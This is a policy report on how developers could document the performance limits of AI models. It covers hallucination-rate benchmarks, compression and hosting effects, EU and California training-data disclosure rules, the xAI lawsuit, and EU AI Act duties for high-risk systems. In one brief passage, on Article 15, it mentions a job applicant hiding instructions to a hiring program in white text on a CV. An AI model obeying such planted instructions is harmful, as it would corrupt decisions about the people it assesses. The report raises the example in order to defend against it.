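Developers can interpolate between document lengths but not between languages, so they have to test each language and list those that meet the minimum. Many published results are of little help with this. Huang and colleagues tested only in English. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains how the testing firm Artificial Analysis compares models, includes a multilingual test but keeps it outside the nine that make up the main index. A Polish law firm can therefore learn little about how well a model reads Polish from its high place on the index.

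When a question goes beyond what a model knows, it can admit this or guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured how models respond using 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The firm's current version has 3,000. It reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

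The denominator leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right. Most of its answers could still be correct.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

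The firm also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Together, the published figures give the approximate results per 100 questions for four models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
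| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has the highest net score of any model, but it gives six times as many wrong answers as Argon. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Fable, while a helpline where nobody checks the answers might prefer Argon and pass the half of questions it leaves unanswered to staff.

The effort setting also affects the rate. The table's Gemini figures are for high effort and its Claude figures are for maximum effort. At medium effort, Carbon's rate drops to 4%, so a deployer who raises the effort to get better answers may also get confident mistakes more often.

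These rates are for factual recall and do not apply directly to a summariser that is given the contract. But they show that a developer can measure silent failure and report it separately from accuracy.

### Compression and hosting

Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, usually through quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points, but the reasoning changed more than the scores. In one small Llama model, skipped steps accounted for 44% of wrong answers before compression to a 4-bit format and 78% after. A person checking the compressed model's reasoning for errors would have to look for different mistakes.

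Applying the 3.1-point figure to a large model would be risky because, according to *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), compression hurts language models more as they get larger. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) suggests that an early warning may be possible, since a developer who knew which ability fails first could test it after each round of compression.

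Customers may not know that a model has changed in this way. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host it, and each chooses its own software and settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared these hosted versions with a copy it ran itself, following the developer's instructions. On a test of tool use, its own copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 37%, while some hosted versions scored 22%. The online shop's refund agent could therefore fail to process refunds even if its model performed well in the developer's tests.

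Compression is only one possible reason a model's scores differ between hosts. Some hosts handled tool calls differently, and others cut off long answers before the model had finished reasoning. The strictest output limits reduced GLM-5.2's scores on a science test to half the reference score or less. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, matched the reference.

In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison drew attention to a test with a larger gap, in which most hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 93.3% and CompactifAI scored 36.7%. CompactifAI's press release had advertised highly compressed models that "retain original accuracy".

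### When conditions combine

As with the weld photographs, a developer has to test combinations of conditions as well as single ones. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on long texts. Several did quite well on the basic version of the task, but every model's performance collapsed as the researchers made it harder in several ways.

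The contract summariser could have the same problem. Suppose scanned pages raise its error rate on short contracts from 2% to 3%. The company might add one point to the 9% error rate for long contracts and expect 10% on long scanned contracts. But a scanning error in a definition on page 2 affects every later clause that uses the term, and a long contract has more of those clauses. The true rate might be 20%, and the company would have to test the summariser on long scanned contracts to find out.

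Testing every combination soon becomes a lot of work. Three lengths, two formats and four languages make 24 combinations, and each needs its own set of contracts. A company could reduce the work by testing the combinations its customers use most, plus those near the stated limits. It would then have to state which combinations it left out.

Some interactions involve settings that customers never see. In the counting study, a Qwen model found a single item in a 100,000-token text in 22 of 30 attempts without extended reasoning, but in only 14 of 30 with it. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, the model had used up its 4,096-token output limit, so extended reasoning needed a higher limit. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that differences in test set-up and model access can also affect published scores, which makes them difficult to compare. A performance curve therefore needs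 to be published with its settings, including the effort level, the output limit and the host.

### New versions and the passage of time

The input length at which a model's score falls below a set minimum can change greatly from one version to the next. CodingFleet, a website for programmers, reprints OpenAI's scores on a test that requires a model to pick out the right item among eight similar ones. If the minimum were 80%, GPT-5.4 would fall below it between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, where it scored 79.3%. GPT-5.5 would fall below it only above 512,000 tokens, where it scored 74.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens, according to figures quoted by Willison, so it would stay above the minimum in that range. Limits documented accurately for GPT-5.4 would be far too strict for its successor, at least on this task.

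Newer versions can also be worse in some respects. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on Artificial Analysis's main index compared with GPT-6.1 Sol, but lost 14 on one of the firm's coding tests because it left out key facts more often. Such an omission in a contract summary could be a material error. Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than Argon on long inputs, reaching 96.2% on GraphWalks, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. But a customer who upgraded to handle long documents would also get a model that guesses more often.

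A model's score can change because the test has changed. When Artificial Analysis removed questions from its factual test that had become too easy, most models' net scores fell. The firm labels the drop as the result of a change in the questions, since otherwise a buyer might think the models had deteriorated.

Performance in use can also decline while the model and the test stay the same. If a new law changes the standard wording of leases, the summariser may start missing clauses that it used to find. The original test contracts contain the old wording, so repeating the test would not show the decline. To detect it, the company would need to keep adding recent contracts to the test and have lawyers check the summaries.

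Developers also revise figures they have already published. Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had raised some of Astra's published scores and kept changing others after launch. Anthropic (2026) added a dated list of corrections to its June system card, including one to the effort setting at which Claude Fable 5 had done best on a test. Customers can use such a list to check whether a figure they relied on has changed.

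## Training-data provenance rules as a model

Since August 2025, any developer that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training data. California has had a similar rule since January 2026. These provenance rules are an obvious template for a duty to document operational limits, because they also apply to a model before its uses are settled.

### What developers have to disclose

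The EU rule is Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's rule, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), has no form but lists twelve topics, which are set out in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*.

| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-source developers | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California |
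| Since when | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones | 1 January 2026, for releases going back to January 2022 |
| Amount of data | One of three size bands for each type of data | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest | Sources or owners |
| Data scraped from the web | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, and the top 10% of web domains by amount taken | Sources or owners, and collection dates |
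| Licensed data | Whether the developer used any, and of what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Personal data | Whether the developer used its customers' data, and from which services | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models produced it | Whether the developer used any |
| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the data include protected material |
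| Updates | Every six months if further training changes the content, or sooner if the change is significant | Before each substantial modification |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |

The level of detail in the EU summary depends on how the developer got the data. Suppose a local newspaper wants to know whether a developer trained a model on its articles. If the developer scraped them, it has to list the newspaper's web address only if the site is among the top 10% of domains. For small companies, the cut-off is the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If the articles came in a public dataset, the developer has to name that dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type. If they came through a licence from the rightsholder, the developer only has to tick a box, without naming the rightsholder,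 on the grounds that the rightsholder already knows about the deal. The European Commission recommends but does not require that developers answer questions about domains below the cut-off.

The size bands are also broad, so a developer that trained on 2 trillion tokens of text ticks the same box as one that trained on 9 trillion. Developers do not have to disclose their mix of sources, because the European Commission wanted to protect how companies select and combine their data.

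California's list goes further on some points. A developer has to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether and why it cleaned them, and when it first used them. Under the definitions in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), "train" includes testing, so the developer has to describe its test data too, though not the test results. The law exempts systems that serve only security or the operation of aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It requires a "high-level summary", but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law does not define "high-level" and has no provisions to protect trade secrets.

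The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that a legislative committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement. California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the rule.

### What developers have published

Large developers were slow to comply with the EU rule. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing new models since August without a meaningful summary of their training data. OpenAI and Google had included only very brief descriptions in their model cards.

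A month later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary. They graded all five on up to 242 criteria, such as whether the developer had given contact details. Each criterion earned no, half or full marks, and the important ones counted for more.

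The summary for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Bria, which makes image models, got an A for usefulness even though its summary disclosed little, because it had used only licensed data. Blankvoort and colleagues also did not check the summaries against training records, so a complete but false summary could have scored well. They acknowledge that nobody with a stake in the summaries, such as rightsholders or regulators, helped validate the usefulness scores.

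Summaries became more common as August 2026 approached, when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, gained the power to impose fines. Around mid-2026, Maynard, who compiles the summaries on a personal website, had found them for eleven models from seven developers. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gave a much higher count. The two searches used different methods, so more thorough searching may explain some of the increase. Still, the timing suggests that the prospect of fines led companies to publish summaries after ignoring the duty for months.

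*GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and many Google models among those for which the lab could not find a training-data summary. Some of these summaries may exist on pages the lab missed, since it had great difficulty finding some of the others and came across pages from Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident.

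Completed forms can also be hard to compare. According to Maynard, Google answered only three of the six questions about data sources in its summary, so readers cannot assume that a blank means "no". Companies may not have to fix such gaps soon. In July, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office would probably begin with priorities such as safety and security.

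There is less evidence from California, and all of it describes individual disclosures. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes early disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised, with no details of particular datasets. According to Popular AI, OpenAI covers its systems together and lists public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. That description would probably fit most large chat models.

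A duty to document limits could produce equally vague statements unless the law required figures. "Performance may decline on very long documents" is a high-level summary of a limit, but it would not help a law firm with a 90,000-token contract.

### xAI's case against California

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It published a brief disclosure the next day and is resisting any duty to reveal more.

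xAI makes three arguments against the law. First, it says the law forces it to disclose trade secrets, which destroys its property without compensation and so violates the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Second, xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech limits the government's power to make a company speak. Third, it argues that the law is too vague, partly because it leaves "dataset" and "data point" undefined.

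On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the order in detail. The judge found xAI's trade-secret argument too abstract because the company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its data-cleaning methods distinctive. In response to xAI's claim that the law was vague, he observed that the company used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

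The speech argument came closest to succeeding. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a law closely tailored to it. The judge instead treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products. The test for commercial speech is easier to meet, since the law has to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but the company had to show that it was likely to.

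xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI summarises the two sides. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

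The ruling could affect a future law on operational limits. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, warns that the case could invalidate or weaken transparency laws across the United States. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

A developer would have a weaker trade-secret argument against a duty to document limits. A trade secret is valuable because outsiders do not know it, and the owner must have tried to keep it secret. But any customer of the contract summariser, including a competitor, can measure its error rate at 100,000 tokens. The company has a better claim to secrecy for its private test contracts. Publishing them could also ruin the test, since developers might train on them. A law could require the results without the contracts, but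 outsiders could not then repeat exactly the same test.

The speech argument could favor either side. How well a product works matters even more directly to a buyer than where its data came from. But a performance boundary depends on a minimum that someone must choose, so a company could object that the state was forcing it to express an opinion about what is good enough. Vagueness would be a bigger problem than in xAI's case, because people in the industry know what a dataset is but do not agree on what counts as a material error in a contract summary.

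### Records of the past and estimates of performance

A question about provenance has a correct answer that does not depend on how anyone later uses the model, and a developer can usually find that answer in its records. The records may be incomplete, and the European Commission allows developers to leave gaps for models released before August 2025 if they explain why.

The answer to a question about a performance limit depends on how the developer asks it, as with the contract summariser's boundary. The developer may also have no answer. If it has never tested Polish contracts, for example, it has no error rate to disclose for them.

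A law that requires developers to document performance limits also has to require them to test for those limits. If the duty covered only the limits a developer already knew about, a company could shorten its list by testing less. A provenance rule, by contrast, can mostly rely on existing records.

Outsiders can check performance more easily than provenance. A law firm that doubts a stated error rate can run its own contracts through the summariser. The newspaper could search its server logs for the developer's crawler, which the EU summary has to name, but a visit would show only that the crawler had reached the articles, not that the developer had trained on them. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

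Even so, it may be hard to prove that the stated rate is false. Suppose the company reports errors in 5% of summaries, and the law firm finds errors in nine of 100. If the true rate were 5%, about 6% of such samples would still have nine or more summaries with errors. Finding errors in 90 of 1,000 would all but rule out chance, but the company could reply that the firm's contracts contain more cross-references than the ones the company tested. A false statement about provenance is easier to disprove once somebody has the evidence. A single download log could show that a developer used a dataset it had denied using, but the developer normally holds the log.

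### Updates and usefulness

Provenance information accumulates, so developers can build on earlier summaries. When a company modifies someone else's model enough to become its provider under EU law, it has to describe only the data it added and link to the original summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) likewise applies to both the original model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

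Performance limits are not cumulative in this way. Further training on English leases might make the summariser better at handling leases but worse at reading Polish, so the company would have to repeat both tests. Performance can also change without new training, for example when the company edits the program's instructions or moves the model to another host. A six-month update cycle would therefore be too slow for many products.

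California's trigger for updates is more suitable. Under AB 2013, a modification is substantial if it materially changes a system's functionality or performance. To know whether performance has materially changed, a developer must measure it before and after the modification. The law already depends on some of the testing that a duty to document limits would require, although it does not require developers to publish the results.

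Provenance is less useful to deployers, but it can give them clues. The law firm Perkins Coie quotes a rationale for AB 2013 that includes helping people compare systems and compensate for their shortcomings. The European Commission suggests that downstream providers could use the training-data summaries to judge how diverse the data are. If a summary mentions no Polish text, a Polish law firm has good reason to be cautious about using the system to summarise contracts. But even if the summary lists a great deal of Polish text, the firm cannot learn from it how often the system misses a termination clause.

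According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must also give downstream providers separate documentation to help them understand a model's capabilities and limitations, so the EU does not rely on the summary for that purpose.

### How far the analogy holds

The provenance rules support the case for documenting limits. They show that a government can require a common public form for general-purpose models without first listing every use. The Apertus summary shows that an organisation much smaller than Google can complete such a form well. A law on limits could also adopt the EU's lighter requirements for small companies and its allowance for gaps that the developer explains, since a statement such as "not tested in Polish" is useful to a buyer. Two common objections to provenance rules are that outsiders can't easily check the disclosures and that the disclosures could reveal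 trade secrets. Both would carry less weight for a law on limits, because performance is easier for outsiders to check than training data and harder to claim as a secret.

The argument against the analogy is that documenting limits takes much more work than filling in a form. The European Commission could ask for the names of datasets because developers had already chosen them. To get comparable limits, a regulator would have to choose the tests, define the errors and decide which languages and lengths matter, which is closer to writing a technical standard than to designing a disclosure form. Compliance with the provenance rules is also discouraging, because the largest developers took months to answer questions about their own records and some of their answers are still incomplete.

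The objection is serious, but a law could avoid part of it by requiring developers to publish test results instead of limits. Suppose the summariser company reports that on 3 March, a named version of its program made material errors in 4% of 500 English contracts, each 50,000 tokens long. That is a fact about the past that the company has in its records, just as it has the name of a dataset. An auditor could inspect the records and repeat the test. The company would not have to say what error rate is good enough, so it would also be harder to argue that the state was forcing it to express an opinion.

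Buyers could then set their own minimum, so a cautious law firm would use the model only on shorter contracts than a more tolerant firm would. Someone would still have to choose the tests. The European Commission received more than 430 responses when it consulted on its rules for general-purpose models, including the template. A list of required tests would probably need at least as much consultation, and more frequent revision, because tests soon become too easy for models.

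## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires developers to document the limits of high-risk systems only, and this requirement does not apply yet. Developers of systems for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, have until 2 December 2027 to comply. For AI that is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, the deadline is 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set both dates when it amended the Act in July 2026. The requirement will not apply to the online shop's refund agent or the contract summariser, because the Act does not list customer service or contract review.

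Five parts of the amended Act matter most for performance limits. Article 13 governs the instructions that developers give to deployers. Article 11 and Annex IV govern a longer technical file for the authorities. Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness, and Article 72 covers monitoring after sale.

### What developers must tell deployers

Under Article 13(3)(b), the instructions must describe the system's capabilities and its "limitations of performance". The developer must state the accuracy that deployers can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. The same applies to robustness, meaning how well the system copes with errors and unexpected conditions, and to cybersecurity. The developer must also describe circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate",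 the instructions must also give performance figures for particular groups of people and specify the input data.

Two more clauses deal with change over time. Article 13(3)(c) covers changes to the system and its performance that the developer had planned by the first conformity assessment. If the system keeps learning after sale, the developer can make those changes without a new assessment. Article 13(3)(e) covers the system's expected lifetime, what maintenance it needs and how often it needs it.

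Suppose a fictional company sells a program that reads applications for office jobs and recommends whom to interview. The company tested it on 5,000 past applications, of which experienced recruiters had judged 500 to be from qualified people. The program missed 30 of the 500, or 6%. The main fields of its instructions might look like this:

| Field | Clause of Article 13(3) | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
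| Intended purpose | (b)(i) | Recommends applicants for interviews for office jobs. A recruiter makes every decision. |
| Accuracy | (b)(ii) | Misses 6% of qualified applicants and recommends 8% of unqualified ones, in a test on 5,000 applications. |
| Circumstances that may affect accuracy | (b)(ii) | Accuracy may be lower for scanned CVs and for people with long career breaks. |
| Risks, including from misuse | (b)(iii) | Recruiters who reject people without reading their applications may discriminate unlawfully. Do not use for promotions or dismissals. |
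| Particular groups | (b)(v) | Misses 9 of 60 qualified applicants (15%) whose qualifications are from outside the EU. |
| Input data | (b)(vi) | CVs in English or German, up to five pages long. |
| Planned changes | (c) | Yearly retraining on new job titles. The company expects to miss no more than 7% of qualified applicants afterwards. |
| Lifetime and maintenance | (e) | Three years. Update the list of recognised qualifications every six months. |

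These entries would probably comply, though no authority has yet had to decide such a case, and they would tell an employer a good deal. The entry on circumstances is the weakest. It names scanned CVs but gives no figure for them, so an employer cannot tell whether the program misses 7% or 40% of qualified people who send scans. Article 13 requires the developer to name such circumstances but does not expressly require it to measure their effect, so the fingerprint company's warning of "degradation" for people with cuts on their hands would probably comply too. A strict regulator could object that instructions without the figure are not "complete", as the article requires, but the article also requires them to be "concise".

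The entry on foreign qualifications does have a figure, but it is based on only 60 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 26%. The Act sets no minimum sample size.

### The file for the authorities

Article 11 requires the developer to write the technical documentation before it sells the system and to keep it up to date. Point 3 of Annex IV, which lists the required contents, covers the system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy for the groups it is meant to be used on, and its "foreseeable unintended outcomes". The hiring company might record there that its program favours people who copy phrases from the job advertisement.

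Point 4 requires the developer to explain why its metrics suit the system. The hiring program gave the right answer on 4,610 of the 5,000 test applications, so the company could advertise 92.2% accuracy. But a program that rejected everybody would score 90%, because only one applicant in ten was qualified. A company that reported only overall accuracy would have trouble justifying that choice under point 4.

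The file must also contain the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If the hiring company had tested scanned CVs separately, the file would include the result. However, Article 11 names the file's readers as the authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations that assess some products). An employer may have only the sentence that accuracy "may be lower", with no right under these provisions to see the file that contains the exact figure. A simple amendment could require developers to copy such results into the instructions.

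Smaller companies may provide a simplified version of the Annex IV documentation. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Companies that choose this option must use a European Commission form, which notified bodies must accept, but the law sets no date for issuing it. The option simplifies only the technical file, so these companies must still give deployers all the information Article 13 requires.

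The Omnibus introduced wording even closer to a duty to document limits. Suppose a staffing agency turns a software company's general document sorter into a tool for ranking applicants. The agency becomes the provider under EU law, and the software company must cooperate with it, including by telling it about "known limitations and failure modes" relevant to compliance. The agency can also get access for testing. But the software company has none of these obligations if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will presumably add this restriction to their terms.

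If the hiring company builds its program on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the hiring company needs to comply. Developers of general-purpose models also have documentation duties under Article 53.

### Performance after release

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to faults and errors, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. The article mentions fail-safe plans as one option. For instance, the hiring program could pass any CV it cannot read to a recruiter instead of rejecting the applicant. This is a modest version of the safe stop that EU law requires of fully automated vehicles, but the Act lets the developer choose the measure.

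For systems that keep learning, the article requires the developer to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. If the hiring program learned from recruiters' decisions, for example, and recruiters mostly followed its recommendations, it would treat its own earlier mistakes as correct answers. The developer must also protect the system against manipulation, for example by an applicant who hides instructions to the program in white text on a CV.

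Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, from deployers or other sources. This can be difficult in hiring, where an employer learns how the applicants it interviewed performed but usually learns nothing about the qualified applicants the program rejected. Measuring those misses after release would require recruiters to read a random sample of rejected applications. The article requires "relevant data" but does not specify any such check.

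The developer's monitoring plan is part of the technical file. The original Act let the European Commission impose a common template for the plan. The Omnibus replaced that power with guidance and a voluntary template, so that developers could tailor monitoring to their own organisations. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to hiring tools. Banks that provide credit-scoring systems can build the monitoring into arrangements they already have under financial law, as long as the protection is equivalent.

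If monitoring showed that the program now missed 10% of qualified applicants, the 6% figure in the instructions would no longer be correct. The company would then have a reason under Article 13 to revise the instructions, although Article 72 does not itself require it to pass its findings on to employers.

### What the Act leaves open

The Act covers the conditions of valid use and performance within them fairly well. It partly covers change over time and contains little about behaviour outside those conditions. No clause requires a developer to test a system at several values of a condition, such as CV lengths of two, five and ten pages, and report the results. The instructions for use therefore need not show where performance starts to fall or whether it falls gradually or abruptly.

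The Act also sets no numerical minimum. Article 9, on risk management, requires developers to test against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. The developer of the hiring system must therefore decide what rate of misses is too high, and could choose 7% or 20%. It is unclear whether deployers would learn which threshold it chose. Article 13 refers to the level of accuracy "against which" the developer tested the system, which could mean either the threshold or the actual result, and an employer would want to know both.

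appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy or robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, and conclude that both require resilience against disruptions to performance. On that reading, a developer could hardly show that it complied without testing some disruptions, but it would still not have to give deployers the resulting curve of how performance degrades.

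The Act also imposes no general duty to search for unknown limits. However, Article 9 requires developers to identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so they cannot avoid looking altogether. This requirement helps with hiring systems, where a wrong rejection may be discriminatory. It helps less when a condition lowers accuracy without creating such a risk.

The wording of Article 13 weakens the duty further. It refers to "known and foreseeable" circumstances that affect accuracy, but to "known or foreseeable" circumstances that create risks. Read literally, the first phrase leaves out a problem that the developer should have foreseen but never tested for. If the hiring company had not checked how its program treats people changing careers, it could omit them from the list. A court might well reject such a literal reading, but a company could argue for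 it.

Practical guidance does not necessarily close these gaps. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, asks whether the developer has documented "accuracy, error rates and limits" and whether it has recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Both are yes-or-no questions. The second goes beyond what the hiring company's instructions show, but a company could answer yes after testing a handful of blurred CVs.

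### Standards to supply the detail

Lawmakers left much of the detail to harmonised standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Following them is voluntary. But once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A developer that applies no such standard must describe in detail in the technical file how it meets the requirements.

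The European Commission has requested standards on accuracy, robustness and information for users, among other areas. These could specify details that the Act leaves open, such as how to choose a metric, how many people to include in a test, and which conditions to vary.

The harmonised standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The delay was one reason the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products.

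The first of these standards, EN 18286, came out in July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, reports that the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026 after publication in the Official Journal. It covers quality management, or how a company organises and controls its work. The hiring company could follow it fully and still have no agreed method for measuring how many qualified people its program misses.

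The standard that should help with that is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a part on accuracy and robustness with a draft dated January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate part, so the numbering seems unsettled. Its summary describes terminology, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". Such a standard could explain how to choose and report an error rate, but it is unlikely to set the highest acceptable rate for hiring tools. The related draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May.

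To catch up, CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a standard can skip the final vote if the consultation on the draft goes well. The bodies then leave comments from the consultation for the next version. So if a national body objected that the accuracy draft required no tests near the limits of use, the first edition could still appear without that requirement. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. The European Commission and the standards bodies can fairly reply that companies need something to follow before December 2027.

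How openly the standards bodies work is also in dispute. An organisation complained to the European Ombudsman after asking the European Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to improve transparency in this work. The complaint matters for documenting performance limits because the committee's members will largely decide how much a developer has to measure.

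### Who checks the system

The hiring-software company would carry out its own conformity assessment, reviewing its technical file and quality management and then signing a declaration that the program complies. No one outside the company has to read the sentence about scanned CVs before the program goes on sale. A developer of credit-scoring software would follow the same procedure.

According to the Omnibus, biometric systems are the only listed use that currently involves notified bodies. These systems include those that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. Their developers may assess themselves instead if they apply harmonised standards that cover the requirements, but this option is not yet available because only the quality management standard is in place.

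For most regulated products, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the existing product law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. If a medical device already needs assessment by a notified body, that body also examines the AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows the relevant standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system itself. If those standards are late, a manufacturer may therefore need an outside assessment that it could otherwise have avoided.

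Under the Omnibus, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety aspects of quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

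Who supervises a system after it is sold depends on who built it. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, with powers to inspect premises, examine records and order access to the system. If a small company built a similar tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority would usually supervise it. Either authority could request the technical file and discover that the figure for scanned CVs was missing, but probably only after employers had used the tool on real applicants.

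### Systems already on the market

A system already on the market before the rules apply is exempt unless its developer later makes "significant changes" to its design. The exemption covers the type and model rather than each copy, so selling one copy in time is enough. The hiring company could make its first sale on 1 December 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without providing the instructions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

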